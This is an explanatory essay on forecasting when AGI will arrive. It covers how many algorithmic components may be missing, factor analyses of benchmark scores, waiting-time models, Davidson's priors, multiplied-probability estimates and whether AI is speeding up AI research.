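AI that learns from video has begun to handle simple physical tasks, such as picking up a cup, but these are much easier than running a kitchen. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos, using more than a million hours of footage. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

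Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that current models can't yet learn continually from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He added that he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

Reasoning and generalisation thus improved greatly within months. Outsiders can't tell how many new ideas this took, because the companies publish little about how they train their newest models. If it took none, these gaps did not belong on a list of missing components.

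### Several ideas, but how hard is each?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the most detailed argument for a longer list in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, a fellow AI safety researcher. Demski gave roughly even odds that AI would be improving itself rapidly and without limit by about 2029. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the work companies such as OpenAI were doing would lead to AGI by 2030.

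Benson-Tilsen argues as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them.
4. So we should be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive, and spread our estimates over a long period.

Benson-Tilsen bases the claim about several ideas partly on evolution, which searched through a huge variety of designs and selected among them by how well a whole life went. A small genetic change that improves a mind only after 20 years of experience can still spread. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs, so he expects them to find the ideas that produce results quickly and miss those that take longer. Demski agreed that this should make AI systems lopsided compared with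 people.

Benson-Tilsen gives no exact number of ideas, only "several" in one place and "a bunch" in another. He is more specific about how hard they are to come up with, saying that most researchers never have one, a lucky researcher has one, and only a great genius has more.

Demski accepts that AGI needs several ideas but thinks they are much easier to find. In his experience, a programmer can often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through a series of small improvements. AI research is similar because researchers can try something and soon see whether it helps. He points out that the argument about steel would have led people to conclude that bridges were a long way off, even when engineers were designing them.

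Someone who attended a live discussion between the two compared AI progress to whack-a-mole, because whenever researchers fix one weakness of language models, another appears. Demski replied that this need not take long, because researchers can try again if a fix fails. They also may not have to find all the ideas themselves, since AI systems can help if they become good enough at AI research. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this help would more than double the speed of the research that matters.

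Benson-Tilsen and Demski identified a likely source of their disagreement: whether a language model can learn the essential methods of thinking from its training. Benson-Tilsen says it can't, because people don't write those methods down. For example, a mathematician publishes the finished proof and leaves out the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to it. Demski expects models to develop many of these methods anyway, as developers train them to reason at length and reward the reasoning that reaches correct answers.

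They also disagree about data efficiency. Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Some of these models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He infers that models need so much data mainly because developers have not tried hard to reduce the amount. Benson-Tilsen replies that GPT-2 is far worse than current models, so the result doesn't show that current models could learn from so little data.

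Some of Benson-Tilsen's predictions are specific enough to check. He predicted that for the next few years, language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that OpenAI released the manuscripts in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

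The manuscripts are evidence against his view of what these models can do, but the prediction was about concepts, and mathematicians will need some time to find out whether the manuscripts contain any concepts they want to use. Demski conceded that language models make basic errors when they try to prove new theorems, and the manuscripts have already made that concession out of date.

The debate shows that two people can agree on the number of missing components and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. If AGI needs five more ideas, the timeline depends heavily on whether each takes a few months of trial and error or a genius's lifetime of work.

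### Is general intelligence compact?

Both sides of that debate assume that general intelligence takes more than one idea. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* considers whether one could be enough. General intelligence is compact if a single method can solve the whole range of real problems efficiently. Otherwise, every efficient general problem-solver combines many narrow ones, each suited to a different kind of problem.

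The two hypotheses predict different amounts of transfer between subjects. If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting share prices, because the same method does both. If intelligence is an ensemble, the system has to learn each subject separately.

The essay favours the ensemble, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which are mathematical results about search. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of 100 boxes, no order of opening them is better than any other. The theorems generalise this to all search methods. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

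The usual reply is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. If prizes tend to be near other prizes, searching near the last one found helps, and a single method can exploit this everywhere. According to the essay, this is true, but the world may not be regular enough for one method to do well at everything. Nobody has measured how regular it is, so the theorems don't settle the question.

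The essay's other evidence comes from people. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as they can human faces. By nine months they are better with human faces. The essay treats this as a sign that even face recognition is made up of narrow skills. But the babies' skill narrowed because of what they saw, as we would expect of a general learning method adapting to its surroundings.

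A commenter on the essay made this point by distinguishing three kinds of intelligence. A simple one applies the same process to every task. A universally adaptable one creates special-purpose processes as it needs them. A specialised ensemble has a fixed set of processes and can do little beyond them. The author replied that by "ensemble" they had mostly meant the universally adaptable kind.

This changes how many components the ensemble hypothesis implies. A universally adaptable system develops its narrow problem-solvers by learning to specialise, so many inventions are needed only if people have to design the problem-solvers by hand. Hardly anyone in the discussion thinks a general intelligence could work that way.

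### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

One advantage of lists of abilities is that researchers can test each item. Hendrycks and colleagues turn their list into an AGI score. Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system that can do everything a well-educated adult can do gets 100. Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, deduction is worth 2 points, induction (working out a rule from examples) 4, understanding what other people believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to rules that change without warning 1. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 in reasoning, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting to changed rules.

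| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

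These were still the only scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' website in August 2026. The newest models would probably do better, at least in reasoning, so one August 2025 model's score of 57 is a poor guide to the state of AI a year later.

The total also depends on how the scores are weighted and combined. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system scoring 90% for speed would get 9 points even if it could not remember anything between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging because it lets strength in one domain make up for the absence of another. Using the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores (the tenth root of their product) instead of the ordinary average would reduce its total from 57 to 0, because it scored zero for memory storage.

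No choice of weights would turn the score into a count of components. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, including 6 points for mathematics and 7 for reasoning. Much of the gain in both areas probably came from a single idea. Developers had begun to give models problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever reasoning led to correct answers, which made the models better at a wide range of problems.

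The number of abilities also depends on which layer we choose to count in the psychological theory behind the list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the theory has one general factor at the top, the 16 broad abilities in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that Google DeepMind's framework describes what a system can do and makes no assumptions about how it does it. The framework lists ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are combinations of the basic eight.

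The faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues also differ from the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use. They include attention and metacognition, which the domains do not, and omit mathematics, reading and speed. Burnell and colleagues think speed matters but leave it out because it depends partly on hardware. They also warn that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack.

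To use the framework, researchers would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues published such profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition did not exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a DeepMind competition to create those tests.

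### How many dimensions do test scores have?

Instead of choosing the number of abilities, statisticians try to find it in the scores. Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. If people who do well on one test usually do well on another, the two tests are correlated. The analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain all the correlations. With a single factor g, a person's score on test i is

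xᵢ = aᵢg + eᵢ

where aᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. If all the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between tests i and j is then aᵢ × aⱼ. For example, tests that depend on g with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 have a correlation of 0.48.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman invented the method in 1904, when he found that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects had roughly this pattern. He concluded that the marks all reflected a general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists still use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, whereas people who talk about AGI often mean the number of things a system can do.

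Researchers now do the same with AI models' test scores. Many use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on DeepMind's framework, and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić found only one that year. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variation and three captured about 97%.

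*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a more recent analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses newer and harder tests. Epoch AI found one large component and a second that was barely distinguishable from chance. Any table of numbers has some patterns by accident, so Epoch AI checked whether the components were larger than those from random data of the same size.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
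|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić, 2023 | 1,232 in the larger of two data sets | A few standard benchmarks | One factor, with 85% of the variation |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | Nearly 80 | 8 | Three components, with about 97% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | One component with about half, and a borderline second |

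These analyses give different results partly because they use different tests. A factor can appear only if some of the tests depend on it, so an analysis with no listening tests can't find a factor for hearing. Missing data also matter, because most models have scores on only some of the tests. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar models.

Correlations between tests can also come from progress over time. Taller schoolchildren tend to know more words, because older children are taller and have learned more. A model from 2026 likewise beats a model from 2023 at almost everything. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests in the same category. Epoch AI cautions that this progress raises the correlations between tests when their results come from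 models released years apart. The general factor may therefore partly measure how recent a model is.

Epoch also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts all models and tests on one scale from the start, so the index would have one dimension whatever the data looked like. People sometimes take the index's smooth rise as evidence that AI capability has one dimension, but the close match between the method's predicted scores and the real ones is better evidence.

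The size of the steps on such a scale depends on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that there is a single quantity to measure. They found that the models that did best on earlier ARC-AGI puzzles were often not the ones people preferred to use, and recommend measuring how broadly a model performs without assuming a hidden intelligence behind the scores.

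### How a thousand elements can look like one factor

Even a perfect general factor would not show that intelligence has one component. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson demonstrated this in 1916 with scores he produced by throwing dice. He suggested that the mind has many small, independent elements and that every test draws on a random selection of them. Tests would then correlate because their selections overlap.

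The calculation is short. Suppose there are N elements, each of which varies from person to person independently of the others, with a variance of 1. Test i uses a share pᵢ of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those elements. The variance of the scores is then Npᵢ. Tests i and j have about Npᵢpⱼ elements in common, which is also their covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

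r = Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

If both tests use the same share p of the elements, their correlation is p. For example, if each test uses 500 of 1,000 elements, two tests have about 250 elements in common and a correlation of about 0.5.

Spearman's single factor produces the same pattern. If one test uses 64% of the elements and another uses 36%, their correlation is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, the same as for a general factor with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. No analysis of the correlations can distinguish the two explanations.

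More elements make the illusion of a single factor stronger. Suppose each test uses half the elements. With ten elements, the number that two tests share by chance is almost always between one and four, so the correlations range from 0.2 to 0.8. With 1,000 elements, nearly all the correlations fall between 0.47 and 0.53.

We can compare this with Epoch's result. If n tests all have a correlation of p with one another, the first principal component captures a share of the variation equal to

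(1 + (n − 1)p) / n

With 39 tests and p = 0.5, the first component's predicted share of the variation is 20/39, or 51%. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks in its index and found that the first component captured about half the variation in the underlying data. This agreement doesn't mean AI models have a thousand elements, since a single underlying ability would fit as well.

In an AI model, Thomson's elements might be the thousands of facts, skills and habits that it learns through one training procedure, rather than separate inventions. One general factor is therefore compatible with one invention and one ability, one invention and thousands of learned elements, or many inventions.

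Factor analysis also describes only the differences between models, a weakness that matters even more for counting what is missing. If no current model can learn continually and all of them score zero on a test of it, the scores don't vary, so the test contributes to no factor, however many inventions it would take to pass. Similarly, every model in these studies relies on backpropagation, so no factor corresponds to it. The method therefore can't detect components that all the models have or that none of them has, and a forecaster needs to tell these two groups apart.

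### One training method, uneven abilities

A second factor would not show that there is a second component either. Epoch's borderline second component separates models that are good at operating computers from models that are good at mathematics and at understanding images and video. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness". It probably reflects a business decision: Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself, and its models improved less in mathematics. Both companies train transformers in broadly similar ways, so the difference more likely comes from what they trained the models on than from an invention that only one of them had.

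Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to do unrelated work to improve each of many separate abilities, but the scores rise together because customers want all of them. The test scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

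If models with high general scores also did well on an unusual task that no developer had trained for, that would suggest the scores reflect a deeper ability shared across tasks. But Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

Abilities in the contingent world are independent in a weaker sense than components are. Improving a model's accounting may take completely different exercises from improving its chemistry, written by different experts, but the training method stays the same. Hundreds of such abilities could remain to be improved, each needing its own data and computing power, without any of them requiring a new invention.

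## From a number of missing components to a date

Estimates of how many components are missing run from none to thousands. Even if forecasters agreed on the number, the date would still depend on how fast researchers find components, whether they can look for several at once, and whether the search speeds up. In the illustrations below, finding ten missing components takes 50 years under one set of assumptions and about nine years under another.

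### Why a late AGI might arrive more suddenly

*Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's summary of a 2010 talk he gave with Shulman, adds a last step to the hardware argument in Shulman and Sandberg's paper. In that step, human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. Critics usually attack the earlier step, from cheap processors to human-level AI, because people could have a powerful computer without knowing what to run on it.

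In a 2010 talk, Shulman and Sandberg said that better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but that better software had often produced larger jumps. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in AI. Since AlexNet appeared two years after the talk, developers have improved AI largely by training networks with far more computing power, so the link between hardware and ability looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

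The two limits have different consequences after AGI arrives. If hardware is the limit, the first AGI will need about the most powerful computers its developers can afford, so they will have little capacity left for extra copies. If ideas are the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers search. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and researchers find the last idea 20 years after they could first afford the hardware to run one AGI. The same budget will then run 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) pointed out that developers could also use it to run an AI much faster than human speed.

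Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early AGI would at first improve at about the pace of hardware, while one that arrived late could lead to a very abrupt change. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth arrival. If they are right, a long list of missing components gives people more time to prepare but makes the eventual change harder to anticipate.

The size of the overhang depends on how much computing power the finished system needs. If AGI needs all the chips a company can buy, there will be no surplus even if it arrives late. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped develop the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), suspects that the first successful methods will waste computing power. A later improvement could then free much of it. Like Shulman and Sandberg, he suggests that if AGI takes a long time to arrive, progress afterward should be extremely fast.

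### When nine of ten components exist

What an incomplete system can do also affects how sudden the change is. Suppose a technology needs ten components and engineers have built nine of them over several decades. If nothing works until all ten are in place, someone who looks only at results will see no progress, even though one more invention would complete the technology.

AI is only partly like this, since language models are useful without continual learning. But the last component can matter more than the ones before it. An AI accountant that does everything except remember its clients from one month to the next needs a person to supervise it, but it may not need one once it can remember them.

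Having nine components out of ten doesn't show that the tenth is close. The missing component may turn out to be several, and the components that researchers find last tend to be the hard ones. Suppose researchers started work on all ten at once, and each was equally likely to be easy, with an average wait of 5 years, or hard, with an average wait of 50. After 20 years, an easy component has only about a 2% chance of still being missing, compared with 67% for a hard one. The missing component is therefore 97% likely to be hard, and the average remaining wait is about 49 years, compared with 5 if all the components were easy.

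People can also assume too quickly that only one component is left. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad discusses the suggestion that we could be one software insight away from an intelligence explosion. Thorstad thinks this restates the claim that an explosion could happen, and doubts that it is evidence for that claim.

### Three ways to wait for N components

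The simplest models assume that researchers have a constant chance of finding each component. Let r be the average number of discoveries a year while they search for one. If r = 0.2, finding a component takes five years on average.

**In series.** Researchers look for the components one after another, perhaps because each builds on the last. Each takes 1/r years on average, so the average wait for all N is

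N/r

**In parallel.** Each component has its own team from the start. With N teams at work, discoveries come at a combined rate of Nr, so the first takes 1/(Nr) years on average. That leaves N − 1 teams, and the next discovery takes another 1/((N − 1)r) years. The last component takes a further 1/r years. The sum is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / r

**In series, with research speeding up.** Research speed grows continuously at a rate of g a year, so after t years discoveries come at a rate of r × eᵍᵗ. The expected number of discoveries by then is r(eᵍᵗ − 1)/g. Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives

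t = ln(1 + gN/r) / g

This is the time at which the expected count reaches N, which is close to the average wait but not identical to it.

The table uses r = 0.2 and g = 0.3. Both values are made up for illustration, so the results show how the models behave and are not forecasts.

| Missing components | In series | In parallel | In series, with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 years | 9.2 years | 5.7 years |
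| 10 | 50 years | 14.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 100 | 500 years | 25.9 years | 16.7 years |

If researchers work in series at a constant speed, a forecaster who is wrong about the number of missing components by a factor of ten will be wrong about the wait by the same factor. The number matters much less in the other two models. Going from 10 missing components to 100 adds about 11 years when teams work in parallel, and under 8 when research speeds up. A forecaster who knew the exact number but not which model applied could still be wrong by centuries.

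The parallel model is fast because it uses more people, with a hundred teams for a hundred components. If one group of fixed size splits up across the components instead, and its members move to unsolved components as they solve the others, the group still makes a discovery every 1/r years and the total wait is again N/r. So the order in which researchers can work matters mainly because it determines whether extra researchers help. If each component depends on the one before, hiring a second team for a later component achieves nothing. Sandberg had this situation in mind when he doubted that 10,000 people could do ten years' work in one.

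In the parallel model, the last few components also take up most of the time. With ten components, the final two take 7.5 of the 14.6 years on average. A count of the components researchers have found would therefore rise quickly at first and then seem to stall.

The growth model depends on the strong assumption that research speed keeps increasing. By the time the expected count reaches N, research is 1 + gN/r times as fast as at the start, or 16 times for ten components and 151 times for a hundred. If research speed doubled at the start and then stayed constant, a hundred components would take 250 years instead of 16.7.

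Forecasts with the same average wait can also differ widely in the chance of an early arrival. If a single missing component takes 50 years to find on average, the chance of finding it within 10 years is 18%. If ten components must be found one after another, at an average of 5 years each, the average total wait is still 50 years, but the chance of finding them all within 10 years is about 1 in 20,000. A forecaster who expects many steps can therefore rule out a very early date more confidently than one who expects a single hard step, even if they agree on the average.

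### Unequal difficulty and extra computing power

None of these models allows for components that differ in difficulty. Suppose nine components take a year each on average and the tenth takes 41. In series, the total is 50 years, the same as for ten components that take 5 years each. In parallel, the wait is about 41 years, compared with 14.6 for the ten equal components, because nearly all of it is spent waiting for the hard component. A forecaster here would do better to study the hard component and ignore the other nine.

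Components may also get easier or harder to find as research goes on. If each discovery makes the remaining components 10% easier to find, finding ten in series takes about 33 years instead of 50. If each component takes twice the effort of the one before, the ten together need 1,023 times the effort of the first, or 5,115 years at a constant research speed. With research speed growing at g = 0.3, the same effort takes about 24.5 years. These estimates differ even though N is ten in every example.

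More computing power can shorten the wait by letting researchers run more experiments, which raises r. It can also replace an idea whose main benefit is efficiency. Suppose a missing idea would let a system learn with a thousandth of the computing power. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in a little over seven years, and developers could then do without the idea.

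This only works if the system can already do the job at a higher cost. More chips won't help a system that has no way to keep what it learns, unless someone finds a workaround. Kokotajlo suggests that developers could pool the experience of all the AI agents in use to make up for slow learning, or retrain a model so often that its inability to learn in between seldom matters. If such workarounds are good enough, continual learning is not a missing component, even though human minds depend on it.

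### Insights at a constant rate

The Median Group, a small research organisation, published a model that counts discoveries directly. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts, the developers listed past AI discoveries that they judged at least as significant as LSTMs, a 1990s design for networks that process sequences. They then fitted a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, or uses a default distribution over that fraction. The model extends the line to the date when all the necessary discoveries would have been made.

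With a straight line, the calculation is simple. If researchers found a fraction f of the insights in the last 80 years, starting from about zero, the rest will take

80 × (1 − f)/f years

The estimate is 20 years if 80% of the insights have already been found, 80 years if half have, and 720 years if a tenth have. It therefore depends almost entirely on the guess about this fraction, f, and the historical data only sets the scale.

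The version of the model that Epoch AI summarises gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2060 and a median later than the year 3000. Under the formula, a median that late implies at least a 50% chance that researchers have less than about 8% of the insights they need. Nothing in the list of past discoveries supports a fraction that low. When Epoch AI's staff rated five such models for trustworthiness, they gave this one only 3% of their total weight.

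The straight line is also open to dispute. Progress would slow if researchers found the easy insights first, and speed up if the search gained more people and better tools. The developers also had to decide what counts as one insight. If they had split each entry on the list in two, the numbers of past and future insights would both have doubled, and the date would have stayed the same provided f was unchanged. This kind of model therefore depends more on the proportion of the work already done than on the total number of insights.

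A separate forecast in the same review resembles the parallel model. It concerns whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. Emulation requires enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a way to scan a brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. The forecast draws a random date for each requirement and takes the latest, which gives a median of 2064. Epoch AI objects to drawing the dates independently, because better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

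### Davidson's surprising result

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet succeeded. In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/X, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is

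1/(X + n)

Davidson's central choice is X = 300. After 64 years without success, from 1957 to 2020, the yearly chance is 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule for estimating an unknown probability, corresponds to X = 2 and gives 20%. Davidson rejects it because it implies even odds of success in the first year, which nobody in 1956 should have expected.

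He then measured effort in other ways. His central settings give 8% if an attempt is a fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Across all his measures of effort, the estimates differ almost fourfold. His overall estimate, which combines these versions and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, is about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

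Splitting AGI into several components made much less difference. In what Davidson calls the conjunctive model, researchers need all the components but can solve them in any order, while in the sequential model they have to solve them one after another. The conjunctive model slightly raised the chance of AGI by 2036, by a factor of between 1 and 2, and the sequential model had a similar but stronger effect, although we might expect both to lower it.

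This is because Davidson held the chance of success in the first 100 years constant. He argued that someone who thinks AGI needs many steps will already have chosen a low starting probability for that reason. With the total fixed, extra steps move probability from the early decades to the later ones, as in the earlier example, where ten steps made success within 10 years so unlikely. The early decades have now passed, so more of the probability lies ahead than in the one-step model. With ten steps in sequence, the yearly chance of success overtakes that of the one-step model after about 50 years of research.

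This result assumes that we don't know how many of the steps researchers have completed, so only one might remain. The chance would be lower if we knew that several remained, but Davidson wanted to avoid judgements about the state of AI research. He also described an extreme case with 100 components and a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, in which he instead held fixed the chance of success in the first 500 years. AGI within the first century of research then becomes very unlikely. He thought this deserved some weight, but that being confident in it was unreasonable.

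Davidson's models treat the components as independent in difficulty, so solving two of them easily gives no reason to expect the third to be easy. He admits that this is fairly unrealistic. He also suggests that future work could treat the number of components as uncertain, since in his models the user chooses it.

### Multiplying probabilities

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten conditions and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. It sets a high standard, requiring AI that does nearly all valuable human work at or below human cost.

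| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
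| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Only the top two rows are about missing ideas, and together they give a 24% chance. Costs, robots, factories and world events reduce this to 0.4%, so most of the pessimism is not about how many components researchers still have to invent. If AGI means an AI system that can do the cognitive work people can do, robots would not be necessary, and the price would matter less.

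The usual objection to such calculations is that the steps are correlated. Suppose there are ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening in time. If they are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But suppose AI progress in general is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is about 17%, nearly thirty times higher. If the early steps happen in time, progress is probably fast, so the later steps should get higher probabilities.

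Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a small number, but say their estimates are conditional. For example, they assume that a world with AGI in sight would build chip factories far faster than ours does. They also argue that some correlations work in the other direction, since AGI could make war and heavy regulation more likely.

Their reply deals with the logical error but not with how hard such estimates are to make. To judge the chance of cheap robots, a forecaster has to imagine a world where machines already think as well as people, learn faster and cost less than $25 an hour to run. Those machines could help develop the robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do expect AGI to speed up robotics, but they doubt that AI will greatly speed up chip design, where they think physics limits further gains in energy efficiency. Someone who expects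 AI to help more can use the same ten conditions and get a much higher probability.

### One hard discovery, then very little work

At the other extreme, Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a new kind of AI to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between first looking relevant to AGI and reaching superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially everything. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, about the longest he expects this stage to last. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, puts the corresponding effort for language models at millions of person-years.

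Byrnes thinks language models will never become AGI and that researchers must first discover a learning algorithm more like that of the human cortex. The 30 person-years would start only after that discovery. He expects most of the work to come before the new approach shows any promise. In terms of the waiting-time models, he expects one component with a long and unpredictable wait, followed by others that take almost no time.

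Byrnes argues that to look relevant in a world full of language models, the new approach would have to do intellectual work that they can't. He can't think of any obstacle that would hold it up for long after it got that far. He compares it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, and very little more to get it far beyond that.

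He also points to the 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the details of the brain. He expects that once researchers understand in outline how the brain learns, they will be able to use these details quickly if they get stuck. If so, c(B|A) is small for nearly every component B other than the main algorithm A. A forecaster would then need to estimate only the wait for A, even if many of the brain's mechanisms matter.

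The weakest part of the argument is the claim that one such algorithm exists, because the evidence for a uniform cortex also fits a large toolkit that every area shares. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for many years and then produce a sudden breakthrough, though he offers wheeled suitcases as a case where this happened. His estimate of the effort also does little to narrow the date. He guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, and nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about when someone will make the main discovery.

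### Is AI speeding up the search?

AI can now do some AI research, so g may be larger than in the past. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

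These findings are compatible. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does that share s times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With a = 0.26, research would become only 1.35 times as fast even if AI did its share instantly, because the other 74% would still take people as long as before. To double the speed, AI has to take over at least half of the work. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because the share of projects that Claude leads is not the same as a share of working time, and AI may also let researchers try things they would otherwise have skipped. But it shows why automation can rise steeply while speed rises only modestly, at least at first.

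Discoveries are another possible measure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that if discoveries are hard to track, any acceleration will look smaller than it is. It is also hard to tell how much of a discovery to credit to AI. In one case that METR describes, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and left the mathematical decisions to the model. METR points out that experts may still have helped to choose the problem, train the model or check the answer, even though such a general request seems to show that the model needed no expert.

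Mathematics may also be a poor guide to how fast AI can find missing components. A computer can check many proofs with little computation, but testing a new learning method may take a long and expensive training run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could speed up AI research indefinitely on existing hardware. AI systems might produce a thousand promising ideas a day, but their developers might have only enough chips to test ten. The speed of research would then depend on the supply of chips and on how well the systems choose which ideas to test.

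Ideas can also get harder to find. According to the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad makes this point about hardware. Computing capacity doubled about every 18 months for a long time, while the effort put into design kept increasing. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose argument Thorstad criticises, had attributed the doubling to roughly constant effort. If AI research is similar, part of any growth in effort only keeps the pace constant, and g is lower than the growth in effort suggests.

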